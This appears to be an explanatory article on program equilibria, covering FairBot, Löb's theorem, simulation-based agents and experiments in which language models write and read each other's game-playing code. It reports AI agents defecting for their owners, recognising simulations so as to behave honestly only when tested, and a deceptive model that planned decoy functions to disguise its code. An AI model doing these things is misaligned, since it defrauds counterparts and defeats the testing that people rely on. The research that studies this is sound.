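The kernel's task is also simpler because an eBPF program's safety doesn't depend on any analysis the program makes of the verifier. But if two agents each cooperate only after certifying that the other will cooperate, each certificate depends on the other. An analyser that followed every path through the other agent's code would get into the same regress as Howard's two programs that simulate each other.

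## Agents written in a language where cooperation can be decided

Two agents that each wait for a certificate about the other can escape this regress if they are written in a restricted language, one in which anyone can work out what happens when two agents meet. The simplest such language lets an agent test only whether its opponent's text is identical to its own. Howard's MIRROR is an agent of this kind, and every match between such agents is easy to decide.

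However, cooperation then depends on details unrelated to behaviour. Suppose 100 players all want to cooperate, but they write MIRROR in ten different programming languages, with ten players using each. Each player meets the other 99 once, cooperates with 9 and defects against 90, and earns 9 × 3 + 90 × 1 = 117 points. If all 100 used the same text, each would earn 297.

An agent could instead cooperate with every program on an approved list. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that the agent's author has to work out in advance which programs would cooperate in return, so the agent does none of the reasoning itself. Two programs also can't each list the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other.

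### Decision trees

Van der Hoek and colleagues wanted agents to respond to what an opponent's program does, regardless of how it is written. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so the team replaced programs with decision trees. Each branch of a tree has a condition on the players' moves, which may include moves not yet made. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tree amounts to the rule "cooperate if this condition holds, otherwise defect".

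An outcome is coherent if each player makes the move that its own condition requires. One checks an outcome by assuming that the players make those moves and evaluating each condition. This is a simple case of model checking, a standard method for testing whether a finite system satisfies a logical formula. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the conditions.

| Player 1 cooperates if | Player 2 cooperates if | Coherent outcomes (player 1's move first) |
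|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | Cooperate, defect |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Both cooperate | At least one cooperates | Both cooperate; both defect; defect, cooperate |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |

In the second row, neither player can cooperate with a defector. Player 2 could write the condition as "player 1 does not defect" without changing anything, so this approach avoids MIRROR's problem with spaces and programming languages. But the conditions don't determine whether the players get 3 points each or 1 point each. In the last row, player 1 copies player 2 and player 2 does the opposite of player 1, so no pair of moves satisfies both conditions.

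Barasz and colleagues object that a method which may return several outcomes, or none, doesn't tell an agent what to do. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare this to ordinary games, which can also have several Nash equilibria. They prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the players' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle, for instance if players respond only to past moves. This result doesn't cover two players who each cooperate if the other does in the same round, the case that matters most here.

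With two players and one round, an analyser has only four outcomes to check. With 100 players there are 2¹⁰⁰, and for an arbitrary number of players, deciding whether any outcome is coherent is NP-complete. The proof turns any logical formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player who may freely choose true or false, and one extra player has a condition that contradicts itself unless those choices make the formula true. The game therefore has a coherent outcome exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

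### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues based cooperation on proof instead. Their agent FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it:

```
FAIRBOT(opponent's text):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent
       cooperates with FAIRBOT:   return Cooperate
    otherwise:                    return Defect
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and their runs can be encoded as numbers, so the axioms can also prove facts about programs. As long as they prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

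It is less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The reason is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955:

*If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P.*

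Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes that if it proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove even this implication unless it can prove the conjecture itself.

Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Below, "provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic.

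1. If A is provable, then B is true, because FairBot 2 cooperates when it finds a proof of A.
2. If B is provable, then A is true, for the same reason.
3. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
4. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
5. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
6. Peano arithmetic can itself prove line 5, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable.
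7. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Line 6 is the main step, and the short proof of Löb's theorem explains it. Logicians can build sentences that refer to themselves, much as MIRROR refers to its own text. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose S is provable. Then Peano arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining the two, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate, and by line 5 they do. So if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is what S states, so the argument is a proof of S. Since S is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

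The proof avoids the regress because it refers to itself once instead of following one agent's reasoning about the other's reasoning. The FairBots have only one possible result, unlike the decision trees that allowed two coherent outcomes.

### Working out any match

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot a modal agent. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it or towards simpler agents. The name comes from modal logic, which here adds a symbol for "it is provable that" to ordinary logic. When two modal agents meet, their moves depend on a finite list of such statements. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the resulting conditions on their moves have exactly one solution, even though they are circular.

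One can calculate the agents' moves in levels. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at all the levels below. The calculated moves eventually stop changing, and the agents actually make those final moves.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable at level 0, so FairBot cooperates. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 on the statement no longer counts as provable and FairBot defects. When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at level 0, so "the other cooperates" still counts as provable at level 1, and they cooperate at that level and every later one.

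The calculation is always short. Once a statement stops counting as provable, it never counts as provable again. If no statement drops out between one level and the next, none will drop out later. A match that involves 20 statements about provability therefore settles within 21 levels.

Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of the logic that modal agents use is PSPACE-complete, even if the formula has only one variable. For formulas without variables, it takes polynomial time. A match has no variables because both agents are known. According to Critch and colleagues, a program that uses this logic is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

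### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so earns 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests. Peano arithmetic must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

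PrudentBot needs some test of this kind because CooperateBot and FairBot both provably cooperate with any agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, so an agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't tell them apart.

The level calculation also explains the extra axiom. Everything is provable at level 0, which is only possible in an inconsistent system. The axiom makes the DefectBot test ignore that level. The last column shows a weaker version that uses plain Peano arithmetic for both tests.

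| Level | PrudentBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against itself | Weaker version against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Like PrudentBot, the weaker version would cooperate with DefectBot at level 0. When two copies of it play each other, each counts this as a failed test by the other, so both defect from level 1 onwards.

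PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, but no agent can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. An agent that earns 3 or 5 points against TrollBot therefore gets 0 against DefectBot.

A game may not have a stable outcome either, even when every match can be worked out. Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) studies matching pennies between modal agents. For any finite list of agents on one side, the other side has an agent that beats them all. Even a player who picks an agent at random can therefore lose almost every time to a well-chosen opponent, and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

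### Proofs of limited length

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that FairBot as defined above isn't a computer program, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable. A real agent has to stop searching for a proof at some point.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, Critch proved that two copies cooperate when k is very large. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Most people expect both searches to end without finding a proof.

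His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose one can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, f(k) is k, and the supposition holds because if a proof of cooperation fits within the limit, both copies find it and cooperate.

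How fast f must grow depends on the proof system. The system must allow abbreviations and a compact notation for numbers, such as binary. It must also be possible to turn any proof in the system into a second proof that verifies the first, without making it too much longer. Critch argues that in practical systems the second proof is longer only by a constant factor. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, and FairBot's limit easily does. Writing the number one trillion takes 40 binary digits, and doubling the number adds only one more. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof.

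The two agents don't have to be copies or have the same limit. Critch's result covers any two agents that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, as long as both limits are large enough and each agent allows longer proofs for opponents with longer texts. But the theorem doesn't give the threshold, so someone writing an agent can't tell whether a limit of a billion characters is enough. Critch and colleagues list calculating the required proof lengths as an open problem.

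Searching also takes a very long time if an agent tries every string of characters. With 100 possible characters, there are about 10⁴⁰ strings of up to 20 characters, and a computer checking 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 300 trillion years. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the agents try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 the researchers left building a working pair of such agents in a proof checker like Coq as an open problem, though they expected it to be possible on an ordinary computer.

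### Surprises

Critch and colleagues compared the bounded FairBot with CUPOD, their agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. When the proof limits are large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot.

Löb's theorem also explains why two CUPODs defect against each other. If there is a short enough proof that they defect, each finds it and defects. From this fact, the bounded form of the theorem implies that such a proof exists. The same argument shows that two FairBots cooperate, because a short enough proof that they cooperate would lead each to do so. Two FairBots earn 3 points each, while two CUPODs earn 1 each. Across several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what two bounded FairBots would do, and about 95% guessed that they would defect.

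When Critch and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved what a bounded FairBot does against CUPOD. They conjecture that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would give FairBot 5 points and CUPOD 0. Running both agents would answer the question for any particular limit, but a simple search would take far too long. Löb's theorem doesn't obviously help, because neither agent's move is a prediction that makes itself true. Critch and colleagues also left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. So the quick level calculation, which decides matches between the idealised agents, doesn't always carry over to programs that people could run.

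Agents that use proofs are much less brittle than MIRROR. Oesterheld shows that four agents all cooperate with one another: FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot, an agent that usually runs its opponent and copies the result, and an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Players could therefore choose among these designs without agreeing on one in advance. None of the four cooperates with an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

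### Conclusions that hold only inside the language

Some of these agents are safe only against opponents under the same restrictions. Barasz and colleagues give the example of JustBot, which cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because a modal agent responds only to behaviour, and JustBot behaves just like FairBot. But an ordinary program can compare texts. If a program cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else, JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0 points. FairBot doesn't have this weakness, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot itself.

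The organiser of a game can keep such programs out by accepting only modal formulas, which a program can recognise from their text. The organiser couldn't reliably identify the Python programs that happen to behave like modal agents, because that is a semantic property. With only formulas to handle, the organiser can also calculate the moves level by level, without searching for proofs.

Two agents written in the language can also miss a chance to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents, WaitFairBot, that resemble FairBot but defect at a fixed number of initial levels whatever the opponent does. FairBot stops cooperating at level 1 because WaitFairBot defected at level 0, and they each get 1 point. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has the same problem with a WaitFairBot that waits long enough.

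### Delegating to a readable program

A neural network is not a modal agent, but it could choose one to play on its behalf. For example, a language model negotiating for a company could submit PrudentBot's formula and let the organiser calculate the move. The opponent would then not need to understand the model's weights. There would be more reason to use a readable delegate as more opponents required one.

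This works only if the model can't override the delegate after the opponent has relied on it. The organiser can guarantee that in a game, and a payment system could do the same by releasing the money as soon as the formula returns "Cooperate". This guarantee is much harder to give if cooperating means keeping a secret for a year, because the network would still control what happens after the formula returns its answer, and the opponent would again have to predict the network.

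Delegation also discards information. If the model has learned that the other company is about to go bankrupt, PrudentBot's formula cannot take that into account. The model could choose a different formula, but only before it hands over the decision. A formula that used more facts would be harder for opponents to check, and they would also need a way to confirm those facts.

Critch and colleagues ask whether their theorems might apply directly to agents that learn instead of searching for proofs. They suggest that such an agent would need to derive beliefs from other beliefs and represent those derivations and the resources they use, and they think highly general reasoners may have these abilities. They also prove a version for agents that randomize their actions. If each agent cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least probability q, then both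 cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1 when the proof limit is large. For q = 0.99, this lower bound is 98%.

But all these results start from a proof that the agents will cooperate if they find a suitable proof. This follows in one step from FairBot's code, whereas nobody knows how to read such a fact from a large network's weights. A FairBot could still cooperate with a network by proving what the network does in this one match, since its response to FairBot's text is a finite calculation. But if the network needs 10¹² operations to respond, FairBot's limit on proof length would have to be more than 10¹² characters for a proof that followed every operation.

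## Agents that run each other instead of analysing each other

A proof that follows a neural network through 10¹² operations is too long to be practical, but a computer can carry out those operations. In a program game, a player only needs to know what move its opponent will make against it. It can find out by running the opponent's program with its own program's text as the input, even if nobody understands how the opponent's program works.

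The simplest agent of this kind runs its opponent and copies the result. But, as Howard pointed out, two such agents run each other forever. A step limit stops this regress but doesn't secure cooperation. If an agent defects when its steps run out, every run above it in the chain copies the defection. If it cooperates, an opponent can use up its steps and then defect.

### One random line

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the regress with a single line. His agent, GroundedBot for short, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent:

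```
GROUNDEDBOT(opponent's text):
    with probability ε:  return Cooperate
    otherwise:           run the opponent against GROUNDEDBOT
                         return the move it makes
```

When two GroundedBots with ε = 0.1 play each other, each run has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other agent and copies its move. The chain of runs ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs, or 10 here. The last run cooperates, and each run above it copies that move, so the two agents always cooperate with each other.

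Oesterheld compares GroundedBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Differences in spacing or programming language don't affect GroundedBot, because it never compares program texts. Oesterheld showed that GroundedBot cooperates with FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot. Because GroundedBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, the modified PrudentBot accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with high enough probability.

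Like FairBot, GroundedBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could exploit it. When Filan raises this in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld replies that exploiting CooperateBot can be risky. Its author might have tossed a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a second program, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. An agent that defects against both gets 5 points from the first and 1 from the second, an average of 3, which is no better than cooperating with both. An agent could still exploit the second program alone, so the author would need a third program to check for that, and so on. Oesterheld accepts that exploiting a CooperateBot is usually worthwhile in real tournaments, where many entries are badly written.

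### How large ε can be

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes GroundedBot easier to exploit. Any opponent that finishes has some probability p of cooperating with GroundedBot. Each run uses fresh random numbers, so the opponent also cooperates with probability p when GroundedBot runs it, independently of its real move. GroundedBot therefore cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average score is

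3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

| ε | Always defects (p = 0) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Always cooperates (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 2.82 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.08 | 3 |

An opponent that always defects earns 1 + 4ε, which is more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating only if ε is above 1/2. But checking only that opponent gives too high a limit on ε. When ε is 0.4, an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time does slightly better than one that always cooperates. If p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, the slope of its score at p = 1 is 1 − 3ε. Always cooperating is the best reply only if this slope is at least zero, so ε can be at most 1/3. The graph of the score against p bends downwards, so always cooperating is the best reply for any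 ε up to that limit.

Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2/3 for that game. Defecting there gains 1 point whatever the other player does, so the p² term disappears and it is enough to check the opponent that always defects. When the payoff is 5, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so an opponent does best to defect occasionally, while GroundedBot is still likely to cooperate.

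### The cost of the runs

The regress was a fault in the agent's design, and a one-line change fixed it. The runs still take time, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long run times as a weakness. Suppose the organiser gives each agent time for 20 runs and enters "Defect" for any agent that needs more.

| ε | Average runs | Chance of needing more than 20 | GroundedBot's average points against DefectBot |
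|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 82% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.67 |

A player who expects mostly GroundedBots would choose a larger ε than one who expects many defectors. As with CONTRARY, an agent also can't finish running an opponent that uses nearly all of the same time limit.

Much of this computation is repetitive, because when two GroundedBots meet, each run only copies the result of the run below it, and the outcome is always cooperation. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests that an agent could check whether its opponent is another GroundedBot and, if so, draw the length of the chain at random instead of carrying out the runs. An agent that doesn't recognise its opponent can still run it.

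### Three or more players

In a game with three players, an agent would want to run both of its opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that this brings the regress back. Each run now starts two more with probability 1 − ε, and the runs multiply faster than they end. Let h be the probability that a run eventually finishes. Either it cooperates at once, or both of the runs it starts have to finish, so

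h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, an agent finishes with probability h = ε/(1 − ε), which is only one in nine when ε = 0.1. An ε above 1/2 would solve this, but the agent would then cooperate more than half the time without running any other agent.

An agent could instead run one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone and it doesn't matter who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can fine either of them 3 points, which go to the other. If player 1 runs player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to fine.

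Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every agent the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each agent counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves immediately. Otherwise, it runs every player, itself included, on copies of the list with numbers removed from the front. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so the count is 2. The agent runs everyone on the list from 0.04 onwards, where they all move immediately, and on the list from 0.35 onwards, where they first run each other on the list from 0.04. The results are like the first two rounds of a repeated game, and the agent then plays the third. It has every player's moves in order, so it can tell who defected first.

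Every run is now certain to end, but an agent can need a great many of them. With three players and a count of 9, which is the average for ε = 0.1, it would need 4⁹ = 262,144 runs. Only 28 of these are distinct, so the agent can store each result and reuse it. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

With a shared list of random numbers, agents that run each other can reach essentially every outcome that Tennenholtz proved possible for programs that compare each other's source code. But the agents have to use the list in the same way, and the proof relies on punishing any agent that uses its own random numbers instead. Filan notes that there are many public sources of random numbers, so strangers would first have to agree on one.

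### Outcomes that stay out of reach

Without a shared list, some outcomes are impossible for agents that only run each other. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

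The threat of hiring lawyers works only if two pirates carry it out. With private random numbers, each pirate runs the others on different numbers and may get different results. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, and is written so that any other pirate who runs it repeatedly sees it defect either every time or never. The other two then each hire a lawyer with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of pirate 1's real move. Both hire one with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9 pieces. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 pieces three quarters of the time and 10 the rest, an average of 13. Pirate 1 therefore averages 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

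Cooper and colleagues prove that agents that learn about each other only by running each other cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers, provided that none of them threatens to run forever. Three copies of a program like MIRROR can sustain it, however, if the program cooperates with exact copies of itself and otherwise hires a lawyer. The obstacle is therefore the pirates' limited ability to coordinate when each has only its own runs to go on, rather than computability or compute.

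Private random numbers are enough when the effects of the players' moves add up, as in the game with fines. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting, but loses 3 if player 1 imposes a fine and 3 if player 3 defects in return. It doesn't matter whether both punishments happen in the same match, so cooperation is stable when ε is below 1/6.

### Paying to run the opponent

The regress arises only when both sides run each other. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, and sending it doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the program returns the $4. If the program returns it with probability p, player 2 earns p(6 − 4p) on average. This peaks at $2.25 when p = 3/4, compared with $2 for always returning the money. If player 1 runs the program twice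 and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, player 2 earns p²(6 − 4p) on average, which is highest when the program always returns the money (p = 1).

These extra runs cost player 1 nothing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) put a price on them in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their example, Alice can trust her $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble told it to defect, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can also walk out, which leaves both with nothing, and she does so if she can't simulate the AI. Suppose she can pay to run the AI first and learn what it will do. The table shows the equilibrium that is best for both at each price.

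| Price of a simulation | Alice simulates | The AI defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $14,000 | 5 times in 6 | 14% | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | At least 20% | $0 | $0 |

As the price of simulation falls in this range, Alice simulates just as often, but Bobble makes the AI defect less often. If she always simulated the AI before trusting it, Bobble would always make it honest, and she could stop paying for simulations. If she often trusted it blindly, Bobble would always make it defect. The balance is reached when she trusts it blindly one time in six, because defecting then earns Bobble an average of $25,000 (1/6 of $150,000), the same as honesty. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth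 $7,000 to her if the AI defects 7% of the time.

A low price for simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because at any positive price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating. Still, Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low enough price creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

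Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, but one of them will keep the profits behind a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the partnership never starts. In games of pure conflict, only the player who simulates can benefit from simulation.

### What a run leaves out

Running an opponent shows its move on one input. In a program game, that is the input that matters, so one run is enough to determine what a deterministic opponent will do. If the opponent uses random numbers, each run is only a sample of its behaviour. If it defects 1% of the time, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it defect at least once.

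Outside games whose possible inputs can all be listed in advance, running an agent has the same weakness as testing it on a fixed list of opponents, because it may behave differently on inputs nobody tried. A purchasing agent that pays suppliers correctly on a thousand small orders may still send the money for a large order to the person who wrote the agent.

Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might also hand over false code, or change the code after sharing it. The method also works only if the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. In a program game it can't, because the input is the same in both cases. But an AI that manages real money can check the date or test whether the bank's server responds. Suppose Bobble's AI recognises Alice's simulation with probability s and behaves honestly only then. Even if Alice simulates it every time, defecting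 earns Bobble an average of $150,000 × s, which is more than the $25,000 from honesty if s is above one sixth. Kovařík and colleagues expect such recognition to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

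## Language models that read each other's game-playing programs

Instead of running an opponent's program, a player can have a language model read it. Earlier attempts to automate this reading went badly. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament could read their opponents' source code but ignored it and moved at random. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the most direct test of whether language models do better. They measured how well models predict a program's moves from its text, then had models write programs to play against each other.

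### Predicting ten moves

The reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. The strategies come from Axelrod, a public Python library, and are 23 to 278 lines long. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the right answers by running the programs.

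They tested three versions of the code. The first kept its original names. For the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, since a name like TitForTat reveals the strategy. For the obfuscated version, they also replaced function and variable names with random strings but left the logic unchanged.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
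|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | Yes | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small | No | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got about 29 of the masked strategies wrong, and about nine more when they were obfuscated. The models therefore seem to follow the logic and not just the names, although they may have recognised some strategies from training. Letting the models reason before answering made a much bigger difference. Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss when it had to answer at once and got about 80% right when it could reason.

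Undecidability doesn't explain these mistakes, because with one fixed opponent and ten rounds, a computer can answer the question by running the program, which takes a fraction of a second. For the 154 strategies that use no random numbers, every wrong answer means the model reasoned incorrectly or didn't reason for long enough. The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

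The other 85 strategies use random numbers, and the models did significantly worse on them. Some of those errors may be unavoidable. For example, a strategy that cooperates with probability 95% in each round cooperates ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a single run determines the right answer, even a reader who understands the program perfectly will be wrong about 40% of the time.

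A correct prediction on SPARC also leaves out information a player needs. "Always cooperate" and tit for tat both count as cooperative, but only the first lets an opponent defect in every round without punishment. SPARC doesn't test how a program responds to another program's code, which is the hard part of a program game. As with the termination tasks in the previous cases, nobody wrote these programs to mislead a reader.

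### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi K2, a language model with downloadable weights, on both sides of each game. Each copy described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each received the other's current code as text while it ran. Each model then saw the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next ten rounds. A match had ten of these rewriting rounds, and the researchers ran ten matches for each pairing.

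They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that holds one red and one blue coin. Each player owns a colour. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

Each model received one of three instructions. Selfish agents had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, and their prompt included a reminder that the opponent would see their code.

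All three types scored best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones moderately. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents in either game.

It is hard to tell how much reading each other's code contributed to cooperation, because players who meet for ten rounds can already reward and punish each other. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments called CoopEval, in which six language models played social dilemmas without reading each other's code. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average score was 0.072 when agents met once and 0.587 when they met repeatedly. It was 0.695 when agents could delegate their moves to a mediator,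 and 0.801 when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on each player's move. Players who can sign such contracts may not need to read each other's code.

### Who does the reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing that code through the program's variables and conditions. Programs used it most in the first rewriting round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and the models settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves.

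The models, however, kept responding to the programs they read between rounds. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new program with the opponent's previous one, and it judged only 9.9% of the programs written after the first round to be unrelated to it. The programs could parse an opponent's code while they ran, but by then the language models that wrote them were doing most of the analysis. The programs' own checks could be very shallow. In one Coin Game match, according to the opposing model's analysis, a program checked only whether its opponent's code handled the wrap-around edges of the grid, which does not show whether the opponent will take the wrong coins.

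A model that reads its opponent's program between rounds sees the previous version while the opponent is writing a new one. Even a correct analysis may therefore already be out of date.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match as Howard's MIRROR does. In each of ten trials, two copies wrote their programs independently and played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce much the same pattern without any comparison of code. A loose comparison is also easier to fool than an exact one, because a defector can copy the features being compared.

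### A program with a disguise

The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote programs GPT-4o classified as feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. Unlike the opponent, GPT-4o could see each agent's strategy described in words as well as its code, so it may have recognised feints that a reader of the code alone would miss.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive agent's plan and program in full. In the ninth rewriting round of a Coin Game match, the agent worked out that its opponent had always followed the same greedy rule. It planned to try each of its own possible moves, predict the opponent's reply with a copy of that rule, and choose the move with the best result. To disguise this, it planned to include a decoy function called naive_greedy_move, describe the program in comments as a slightly improved greedy rule, and never mention simulation in the code.

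Hardly any of this disguise reached the finished program. The researchers had prohibited comments, and the decoy function is missing. Only bland names such as score_after remain, and anyone who follows the main loop can see that the program predicts the opponent's move. The prediction also appears to contain a bug. The program passes the two coins to the opponent's rule in the order it uses for itself, so the simulated opponent treats the wrong colour as its own.

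SPARC suggests that misleading names wouldn't have helped much, since replacing every name lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Disguising the program's logic could work better, especially if the author can test the disguise privately on the model the opponent uses.

### Which agents would spread

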